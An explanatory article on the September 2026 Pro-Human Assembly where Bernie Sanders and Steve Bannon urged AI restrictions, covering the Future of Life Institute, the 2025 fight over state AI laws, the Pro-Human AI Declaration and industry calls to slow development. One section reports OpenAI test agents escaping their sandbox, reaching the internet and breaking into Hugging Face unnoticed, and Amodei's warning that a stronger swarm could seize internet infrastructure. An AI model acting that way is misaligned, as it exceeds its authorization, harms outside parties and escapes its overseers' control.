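# The Sanders–Bannon Appearance at the Pro-Human Assembly and the Left-Right Alliance on AI

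## The two speakers, the organizer and the week before the meeting

On Tuesday, September 15, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Steve Bannon, the strategist behind Donald Trump's first presidential victory, spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day conference in Washington on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Both warned of catastrophe and accused a handful of very rich men of holding too much power over the technology. The two had long been political enemies, and Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026) treated their shared billing as a sign that worry about AI was upsetting political norms.

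### Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon

Sanders is an independent who caucuses with the Democrats. He entered the House in 1991, moved to the Senate in 2007, and ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2016 and 2020. He lost both times, but the campaigns gave him a national following that funds his political work through small donations. His following is strongest among young voters and the labor left.

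Sanders came to AI through his concern about work and wages. In 2024 he argued for a 32-hour week, partly on the grounds that automation and AI had made workers more productive without making them richer. In October 2025 his staff on the Senate's labor committee published an estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The fear of losing control of AI became prominent in his speeches later. In November 2025 he shared a stage at Georgetown University with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who had left Google to speak freely about that danger. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reported that by the day of the assembly he was planning to introduce a bill the following week to ban superintelligent AI.

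Bannon holds no office. He served in the Navy, worked at Goldman Sachs and ran the right-wing site Breitbart News before he took over Trump's campaign in August 2016. He then spent seven months in the White House as chief strategist. Since then, his influence has rested on *War Room*, a podcast and video show for the nationalist, anti-elite part of Trump's movement. He served four months in prison in 2024 for defying a congressional subpoena, but this did not hurt his standing with that audience.

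In 2021 Bannon's show, *War Room*, brought on the writer Joe Allen to cover transhumanism, the project of remaking human beings through technology, and much of the show's early coverage treated AI as a religious and cultural issue. Bannon turned to legislation in 2025, when he campaigned against a plan in Congress to stop the states from regulating AI. In 2026 he signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a statement of principles with signers from left and right. He is still an ally of President Trump. Reuters noted that he had criticized Trump's handling of AI but blamed the technology companies for it.

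The two men had some common ground before AI. Both had opposed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that Trump abandoned in 2017, and both had built political support on anger at the 2008 bank bailouts. In 2026 they also had a common target in the AI industry, which each could fit into the story he already told about the country.

### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit advocacy group, organized the assembly. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded FLI in 2014 with four others, including Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, and the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre. Tegmark still leads the group, whose stated purpose is to steer powerful technologies toward benefit and away from large-scale disaster. It has worked on nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well as AI.

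Two gifts stand out in FLI's finances. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015, which FLI used for research grants on AI safety when few others would fund the subject. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave Shiba Inu tokens, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, worth roughly $665 million on paper. Technology fortunes thus helped build the organization that hosted an attack on technology billionaires, and Musk now runs a company in the AI race.

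FLI is best known for an open letter of March 2023, which asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No major laboratory stopped. In October 2025 FLI went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

### Superintelligence, a pause and the two routes to a rule

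Superintelligence means AI that would outperform humans at most or all mental tasks. The word describes a level of ability, so people can disagree about how close it is, and anyone who wants to outlaw it has to define that level. The fear is that a system better than people at planning, persuasion and programming might pursue aims its makers never intended, and that they could not correct it or switch it off.

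A pause on advanced AI is a temporary halt to building more capable systems. It need not affect systems already in use, and it ends on a set date or when developers have met some condition. A ban on superintelligence would be permanent, but it could still allow plenty of work on AI below the banned level. In 2026 the companies used the word "pacing" for a weaker measure than either, in which development continues more slowly, with more time for checks.

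Sanders and Bannon also differed over who should make the rules. For Congress to make them, the House and Senate must pass the same bill, which the president then signs or vetoes. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Through executive action, the president can issue an order or take another measure within days, but only under powers that existing law already gives the president, and a successor can withdraw it.

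Sanders wanted Congress to act, while Bannon wanted Trump to issue an executive order. Bannon's approach had the advantage of speed, because the House was due to leave Washington that Thursday and stay away until after the November elections, according to Shepard and Birnbaum. Sanders's approach also depended partly on Trump, who could veto any bill Congress passed.

### From the Hugging Face break-in to Coxon's resignation

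Much of the alarm that summer came from inside the industry. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on June 10 that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted government to have the power to block dangerous systems. He complained that policy, especially legislation, moves very slowly compared with AI.

In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could handle cybersecurity problems. The agents got out of the closed environment meant to hold them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models and code. They worked as a group, and nobody at OpenAI noticed while it was happening. No one was hurt and the financial damage was small, but people were disturbed that the agents had attacked a target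 no one had asked them to attack.

OpenAI let outsiders examine the records, though no law required it to. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety group, spent six days on the case and published 91 pages in late August. Platformer, a technology newsletter, described alarmed messages spreading within hours of publication. By then the incident had reached Congress, where Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a 15-page AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu gave the break-in as one of his reasons in a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *AI #179 Part 2*.

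On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" ("frontier" is the industry's term for the most capable models). It asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei among the signers, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. On July 29, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

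The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why people would ask the government to act even though the heads of the companies already agreed. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would do better if all held back, but each party gains by continuing whatever the others do. A laboratory that slows down alone loses customers and investors to its rivals, while the frontier advances at much the same speed. A government that binds every laboratory at once removes that penalty.

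Some insiders still expected voluntary restraint. On September 6, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. He hoped slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

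Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced it on the social network X. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had thought was the more careful of the two. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) also reported his concern that people were underestimating what the systems could do.

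Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. His agreement made Coxon's resignation letter harder to dismiss as one man's opinion. Coxon also did not stand to profit from the timing of his departure. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he told an interviewer that he had left two months before his stock options would have vested. This doesn't show that the forecast of extinction is right, but it does show that the worry was not confined to outsiders or people with a grievance.

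### What Amodei promised and what he asked for

On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a 3,800-word essay that gave two reasons for his change of mind (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next AI. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and Amodei feared it could move too fast for anyone to understand the results.

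The other reason was the Hugging Face incident. He thought a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could take over much of the internet's infrastructure within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He refused to treat the incident as OpenAI's failure alone, because milder ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

He also argued that the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense at the time. That year's models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, so an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could reduce the risk a great deal if researchers used it to work on alignment.

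The plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company admits outside evaluators with roughly the access an employee has, to check that it keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, with due attention to whether anyone can verify compliance.

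Anthropic's commitment in the essay was narrower than the promise to slow down that news reports described, though the essay's tone invites that reading. The only commitment Anthropic made immediately and on its own concerned the evaluators. Amodei set no lower speed for his own company, and he wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

He wanted a good deal more from governments. He wanted them to require every other frontier company to accept evaluators too, and to help with forms of coordination that are legally difficult because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Shepard and Birnbaum added that he urged lawmakers to make developers more open about their work and to encourage outside audits of new systems.

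Amodei's rivals agreed with him that weekend. Altman had told his staff shortly before that OpenAI was open to slowing down, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). He now replied to Amodei in a post, agreeing that the frontier needed pacing and promising that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators on the same terms. Reece (2026) reproduced the post in *Pacing the frontier* and expressed some surprise that the two men had agreed on anything. Musk also endorsed Amodei's essay. On Monday, September 14, AI-related stocks fell around the world, a drop that Reuters linked to the executives' calls for a slower pace. Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax the same day. By the time Sanders and Bannon took the stage, the heads of three competing companies had said publicly that the technology was moving too fast.

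In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that Amodei was sincere but pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf's best argument concerns the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors are backed by law and the threat of heavy fines, but an evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill, and who earns a fraction of what its engineers earn, has good reason to apply for a job there. Karpf thought a better comparison was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

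The antitrust request also drew criticism. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they too saw a use for safety talks among the companies and proposed a way to structure them.

Karpf's charge of self-regulation is only partly fair, since the September essay called for governments to make the evaluators compulsory. Amodei (2026) went further at the end of November, after Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed that federal law cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pacing of the frontier as a whole. This would not leave the industry to police itself, but it was still far from what Sanders wanted. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because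 authoritarian states might then build it first and the world would lose the benefits. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described federal legislation as largely stalled, with a possible opening in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

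## Earlier left-right cooperation: the 2025 vote on state AI laws and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

Sanders and Bannon had taken the same side on an AI question once before, though they did not work together. In the summer of 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Bannon campaigned against the plan on his show, and Sanders was one of the 99 senators who voted it down. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute began to seek support from both left and right for its own demands. This effort led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which Bannon signed but Sanders did not.

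### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, first proposed in 2024 that Congress bar states from regulating AI while it worked out national rules. Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption. Usually a federal rule replaces the state rules, but this plan put nothing in their place. The House approved a ten-year version in May 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*, as a clause in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, admitted two weeks later that she had not known the clause was in it.

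The clause would have stopped states from enforcing many existing laws as well as new ones. Duffy, in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*, gave rules on sexually explicit and political deepfakes as examples. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposed.

Senate Republicans were trying to pass the plan through budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that are not mainly about the budget. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore required states that wanted additional federal broadband funds to observe the ban, which he now called a "temporary pause". The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted this version, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside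 Privacy.

The two sides disagreed about how much money a state could lose. The text Cruz's committee released in June covered $500 million in new funds. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a later draft put the whole $42 billion program at risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

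Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that Microsoft and Meta made the measure a top priority and that the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it. Supporters argued that companies could not work under 50 different sets of rules and that a slower American industry would help China.

Opposition to the clause was unusually broad. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general objected, as did the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives. On the left, dozens of Democrats in Congress opposed it, and the advocacy group Demand Progress organized more than 140 civil society groups against it, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The Heritage Foundation, which produced the conservative program Project 2025, and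 the liberal Center for American Progress both opposed it too.

### The last day of the fight

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had been the clause's most outspoken critic in her party. On the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, including those on child safety and the use of a person's likeness. With her support, the clause seemed certain to pass.

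The agreement lasted about a day. *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, traced part of the reversal to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. On Sunday night the institute published an analysis showing that the exemptions might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about, and on Monday advocacy groups took it to the Senate leadership.

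Bannon joined in on Monday morning, June 30. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer with ties to Trump's circle, called to ask him for the first hour of *War Room* to attack the compromise. Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* that Bannon had thought the matter was settled, but he gave Davis the hour and they kept up the attack all day. Davis later claimed that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. Davis also urged Trump's aides to keep the president out of the argument, and Trump made no statement. Bannon spoke to Blackburn by phone and promised her his audience's support. Blackburn withdrew from the compromise that evening, and at about nine o'clock she and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the clause altogether.

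Bannon's influence on this is hard to determine. Republican staff members and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis had changed the outcome of the vote, and Jason Van Beek of FLI agreed. Blackburn's spokesperson denied that Bannon had persuaded her. The legal analysis gave her a good reason to withdraw whether or not Bannon called, and both kinds of pressure reached her office on the same day.

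The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause at about four in the morning on July 1. That margin overstates how firm the opposition was. Republicans held 53 seats, so if the Democrats stayed united, the amendment needed four Republican votes. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul already opposed the clause, Blackburn became the third Republican vote, and Susan Collins of Maine became the fourth. The other Republicans then had little to gain by defending a lost provision without Trump's protection. Even Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep it.

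### Why blocking a measure takes less agreement

The senators and groups that defeated the clause had to agree only that Congress should leave state laws alone, not on which of those laws were good. Blackburn wanted protection for children and musicians, while Davis complained that AI companies stole copyrighted work and silenced conservatives. Cantwell worried about consumer protection and warned that the pause could affect state civil rights rules, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

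A federal law would have forced the alliance's members to decide whether a company should have to correct a model whose answers discriminate against a group, or whether that would be the kind of political interference that Davis's allies feared. They would also have had to decide whether parents could sue chatbot makers or only regulators could, and whether states could go further than the federal rule. Each answer would have lost the alliance some of its members. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who opposed the clause, told AP in *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) that she wanted a limited federal law on national security and interstate commerce, with the rest left to the states. Cantwell wanted a national framework that would protect consumers and also speed up American AI.

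The procedure also favored the opponents. They needed 51 votes to remove a clause, and doing so left existing law in force. A bill with new rules would normally have needed 60 votes to advance in the Senate. The White House had set a July 4 deadline for the tax bill, so Cruz had no time to negotiate another compromise.

Transformer thought the ban would probably have passed if it had covered only laws against extreme risks, such as SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That conclusion is discouraging for people whose main concern is losing control of advanced AI. It is a guess, but Blackburn's behavior supports it, since she had been willing to accept the ban as long as she thought child safety and likeness laws were exempt. The 2025 vote is good evidence that left and right could unite against the technology companies, but much weaker evidence that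 they shared a fear of superintelligence.

### Later attempts to override state laws

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption. In December 2025, Trump turned to an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so this one directed federal lawyers to challenge them in court and agencies to attach conditions to grants. The industry also looked to Democrats. Sludge (2025), an investigative news site, found staff from Meta and the self-driving-car company Waymo on the attendance list of a Democratic Governors Association gathering before the order.

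Supporters of preemption in Congress began to offer concessions. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading laboratories, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, despite Trahan's involvement, and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

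A Senate draft bill that became public on September 14, the day before the assembly, would have placed a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. It would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

This kind of offer is harder for a left-right alliance to refuse together than the 2025 proposal, which would have banned state AI laws and offered nothing in return. Someone who fears a runaway AI system might well give up state laws in exchange for a federal power to stop it, but a governor who wants to keep a state deepfake law has much less reason to accept.

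By then, Congress had dozens of AI bills before it (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but unlikely to move quickly. By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither the House draft nor the Senate one.

### From the superintelligence statement to New Orleans

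In October 2025, FLI tried to unite people behind a demand of their own by calling for a ban on superintelligence, with scientific consensus and public support as the two conditions for lifting it. The first signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Bannon also signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

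The statement was easy to sign partly because it was short. It left open who would impose the prohibition, how to measure scientific consensus, and what should happen if another country went ahead, so Hinton and Bannon could both accept it while holding quite different views on these questions.

FLI then set out to write a longer text. Small groups drafted it at several workshops, and Tegmark invited a larger group to a hotel in New Orleans to approve it. Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* reports that about 90 people came and that none knew who else would be there until they walked in. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Nguyen dates the meeting to early January 2026, but the organizer's own copy of the text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute,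 2026), gives January 26 to 28, which is more likely to be right.

The participants came from a wide range of backgrounds, according to the biographies the Future of Life Institute put online with that copy. They included Joe Allen, technology editor of *War Room*, and Alan Minsky, who runs the Progressive Democrats of America. Two Heritage staff members took part, including Daniel Cochrane, who had spoken against the 2025 clause. Other participants came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. There were also parents who had lost children and researchers who expect superintelligence to kill everyone.

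FLI deliberately left out the AI companies. In 2017 it had gathered more than 100 technology figures at Asilomar in California to write principles for AI research, which Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed. By 2026 all three were running competing AI companies. Emilia Javorsky of FLI told Nguyen that corporate views tend to dominate any meeting that includes them, because the companies have so much money and influence.

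The participants agreed quickly without them. Even the least popular principle had the support of 94 percent of those present. That figure should be treated with some caution, because FLI had chosen the guests and had already worked on the text with some of their organizations. But the guests did not usually agree with each other, and Allen was surprised by how fast they reached common positions.

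### The text of March 4, 2026

FLI published the Declaration on March 4. Hardin counted 33 principles, while Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gave 34. The difference comes from the New Orleans draft, which lists the principle on honesty about a system's capabilities twice. The final text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), has 33 principles under five headings.

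| Heading | Most concrete demands | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping Humans in Charge | Off-switches for powerful systems; no systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown; no superintelligence until the two conditions of October 2025 hold | Which systems count as powerful; who judges whether the conditions hold |
| Avoiding Concentration of Power | No government bailouts for AI corporations and no exemption from oversight | What counts as a monopoly; how to share the gains |
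| Protecting the Human Experience | Tests of chatbots for suicide risk and other known harms before release; labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work | Who runs the tests; what result would keep a product off the market |
| Human Agency and Liberty | No legal personhood for AI; rights to see, correct and delete personal data, including data in training sets | How to delete data from a model that has already learned from it |
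| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | Legal liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives | Which conduct is criminal; how severe the penalties should be |

A few of these demands could go into a bill with little change. A ban on legal personhood needs only a sentence or two. The labeling rule specifies which content must be labeled, so a legislator would mainly have to add a penalty and an enforcer. The principle on AI in medicine, law, finance and therapy is also fairly precise because it applies duties that human professionals already have, such as disclosing conflicts of interest and obtaining informed consent.

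Other demands are worded just as firmly but depend on decisions that nobody in New Orleans had to make. The Declaration calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for "prohibited child-targeted systems", so another law would first have to prohibit some child-targeted systems. It also compares chatbot testing to drug testing, but drug testing works because an agency can refuse approval, and the Declaration names no such agency for AI.

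The principles on economic power are the vaguest. One is that the benefits of AI "should be shared broadly", which a socialist could read as a case for public ownership and a conservative as a case for higher wages or cheaper goods. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on how people can control their own data, signed with a note that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before becoming policy. Under the New Orleans draft, signers would agree only with "the spirit" of the principles.

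The Declaration gives little guidance on the issues that later divided Sanders and Bannon. It does not mention China, and it calls for the prohibition of superintelligence without specifying whether Congress, the president or a treaty should impose it. One principle relevant to that choice is that major decisions about AI's role in work and society require democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". Bannon signed the Declaration six months before he asked for an executive order. He could argue that an order restricting AI would meet this standard because Trump won an election and the public would support it, but a Sanders supporter could cite the same principle in favor of a vote in Congress.

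### Who signed

Bannon is listed second among the individual endorsers, between Bengio and Rice. Other early signers from the right included the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Those from the left included the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the businessman Richard Branson also signed. More than 40 organizations backed the text on the first day, according to NBC News' *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*.

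The list later grew to roughly 900 people and 300 organizations, with some entered more than once. Anyone can sign, and the signers include a bus driver, a seventh grader and a few employees of Google and Meta, which FLI had kept out of the meeting. Neither Heritage nor the ACLU is on the list, although both had staff at the New Orleans meeting. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute is on it, but the AFL-CIO, a separate body, is not, despite early reports that it had signed.

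Sanders is not on the published list of signatories, so the Declaration cannot serve as evidence of an agreement between him and Bannon. His closest connection to it is the Progressive Democrats of America, which urged him to run for president as a Democrat in 2016 and signed both as an organization and through Minsky. The Declaration calls for new laws, but no sitting member of Congress is on the list, so Sanders's absence is weak evidence of his opinion of the text.

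Weingarten thought the coalition's size would make up for that. She told Nguyen that her union could press lawmakers on child safety by itself, but that lawmakers would find it harder to ignore several unions, religious groups and some of their own political allies at once. FLI spent up to $8 million on advertising in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, though as a charity it could not endorse candidates. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House called its work "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China. Cruz's side had made much the same argument in 2025.

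Left and right found it harder to stay in one organization than to sign the same text. Humans First, a group that had endorsed the Declaration and where Allen was a senior fellow, held a meeting in a New York church hall that March. Allen spoke for Trump's supporters, and one of the organizers was Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. A month later, Humans First announced that it was now a group of "grassroots conservatives", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. Its new leader was Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran.

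## The assembly of September 15, 2026: who came and what was said

The Pro-Human Assembly lasted all day, and Sanders and Bannon took up only a small part of it. Bannon gave his speech directly after Sanders gave his, and they did not debate. The rest of the program featured union leaders, members of Congress from both parties, bereaved parents, a film star and the Future of Life Institute's own staff.

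### The hotel, the guests and the program

The assembly met at the Marriott Marquis, a convention hotel in downtown Washington. Only invited guests could attend, but C-SPAN, the cable network that covers public affairs, carried the event live. These details come from the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), a hostile article that calls Bannon a fascist and accuses Sanders of giving him legitimacy. Its argument does not depend on details such as where FLI held the event, so there is little reason to doubt them.

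Several hundred people attended, according to a New York Times figure cited in *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). About 90 had attended the New Orleans meeting in January. FLI chose the guests both times, so the larger crowd is better evidence of FLI's growing network than of public opinion.

The two main speeches probably came in the afternoon. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026) still described them as upcoming at 12:05 p.m., and Axios had an account of both online just before 5 p.m. Max Tegmark, who heads FLI, was master of ceremonies. The World Socialist Web Site complained that he introduced the two men in almost the same words, praising Sanders for the courage to "speak truth to power".

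| Group | Who took part | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO; Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers; Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA | World Socialist Web Site |
| Democrats in Congress | Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut; Representative Greg Casar of Texas | World Socialist Web Site |
| Republicans in Congress | Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee; Representative Chip Roy of Texas | World Socialist Web Site |
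| Conservative activists | Amy Kremer of Humans First | World Socialist Web Site |
| Parents | Two parents whose children had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots | Shepard and Birnbaum |
| Academics and business | The economist Daron Acemoglu and the investor Frank McCourt, both named as attendees | Shepard and Birnbaum |
| Film | The actress and activist Ashley Judd | Shepard and Birnbaum |

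The names of the union leaders and most of the politicians therefore rest on a partisan source. They are still believable, because the event was on live television, where false names would be easy to disprove, and most of these people had already taken a side. Weingarten had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Blackburn had led the 2025 Senate revolt against a clause that the House Freedom Caucus, of which Roy is a leader, had also opposed.

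The site is less dependable on the history of the groups it attacks. It dates FLI's launch to Elon Musk's $10 million gift in 2015, but FLI had existed since 2014. It also calls Humans First the successor to Women for America First, which organized the rally in Washington on January 6, 2021. Kremer connects the two groups, but she took over Humans First only in the spring of 2026.

No sitting member of Congress had signed the Declaration, so having at least five on the program, including Sanders, was a modest step forward for FLI. It was only modest because a politician can speak at a conference without accepting any of the organizer's demands. The same was true of Shuler, whose federation had not signed either.

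NPR's preview, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026), described the event as an effort to get Congress to act faster. NPR also expected the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and religious leaders from several denominations to attend. According to the World Socialist Web Site, Roy made a religious argument, telling the audience that God had given human beings dominion over the planet.

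The sessions dealt with different dangers. In a panel on children's online safety, the two parents described harmful and misleading conversations their children had with chatbots before the children died. Judd discussed how AI can reproduce bias against women. FLI's experts covered automated weapons and superintelligence that operates without human oversight, according to Shepard and Birnbaum.

These issues would need different laws, though sharing a program made them look like parts of one problem. Congress could require chatbot makers to protect children without slowing the most advanced systems, and a ban on superintelligence would not change today's chatbots. The parents had an advantage over the other speakers because they described something that had already happened. Two cases cannot show how often chatbots contribute to a suicide, but they explain why child safety has moved politicians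 like Blackburn who showed less interest in the risks of more advanced AI.

### Sanders's speech

Sanders told the audience that AI regulation was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). The rest of his speech was closer to what he says elsewhere.

His complaint about power was that "a handful of the richest people in the world" had made nearly all the decisions about how AI develops. Two weeks earlier, he had called these people "Big Tech oligarchs" and argued that the public, in America and abroad, should determine humanity's future, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). This objection does not depend on any forecast about superintelligence, since someone who expects AI to be perfectly safe could still object that nobody elected the people in charge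 of it.

Sanders said that if AI surpasses human intelligence, it "will escape human control with potentially catastrophic consequences". He was cautious about whether AI would reach that level, citing many scientists who think it could, but he treated the loss of control that would follow as certain. The case for a ban doesn't require that certainty. For many people, a substantial chance of losing control would be reason enough, and that claim would be easier to defend.

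Sanders was more careful about jobs. He said AI had "the potential to eliminate tens of millions of jobs", in a passage that Stan took from Reuters. He added that whole professions could disappear and that young people would find it harder to start work. He seems to have left out the estimate his committee staff published in 2025.

Sanders blamed both parties for the lack of legislation, saying Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" whether Democrats or Republicans controlled it. He called President Trump's ignorance of the subject "truly embarrassing", but asked him to use his summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, scheduled for the following week, to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

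Sanders wanted Congress to write the rules for American companies, but he needed Trump for the international half of his plan, because only a president can negotiate a treaty, which the Senate must then approve by a two-thirds vote. He appealed to Trump in the same speech in which he insulted him. The appeal complicates the usual description of the two men, in which Sanders looks to Congress and Bannon to the president.

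Over the weekend, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace. Sanders welcomed what Shepard and Birnbaum described as the executives' pledges to slow down. He told the audience that this was "a start, but it's not enough". He said a driver racing toward a cliff does not "just ease up on the gas" but hits the brakes. Stan quoted a shorter version that omits the words about the gas, and so loses the contrast between slowing down, as the companies had proposed, and stopping, as Sanders wanted.

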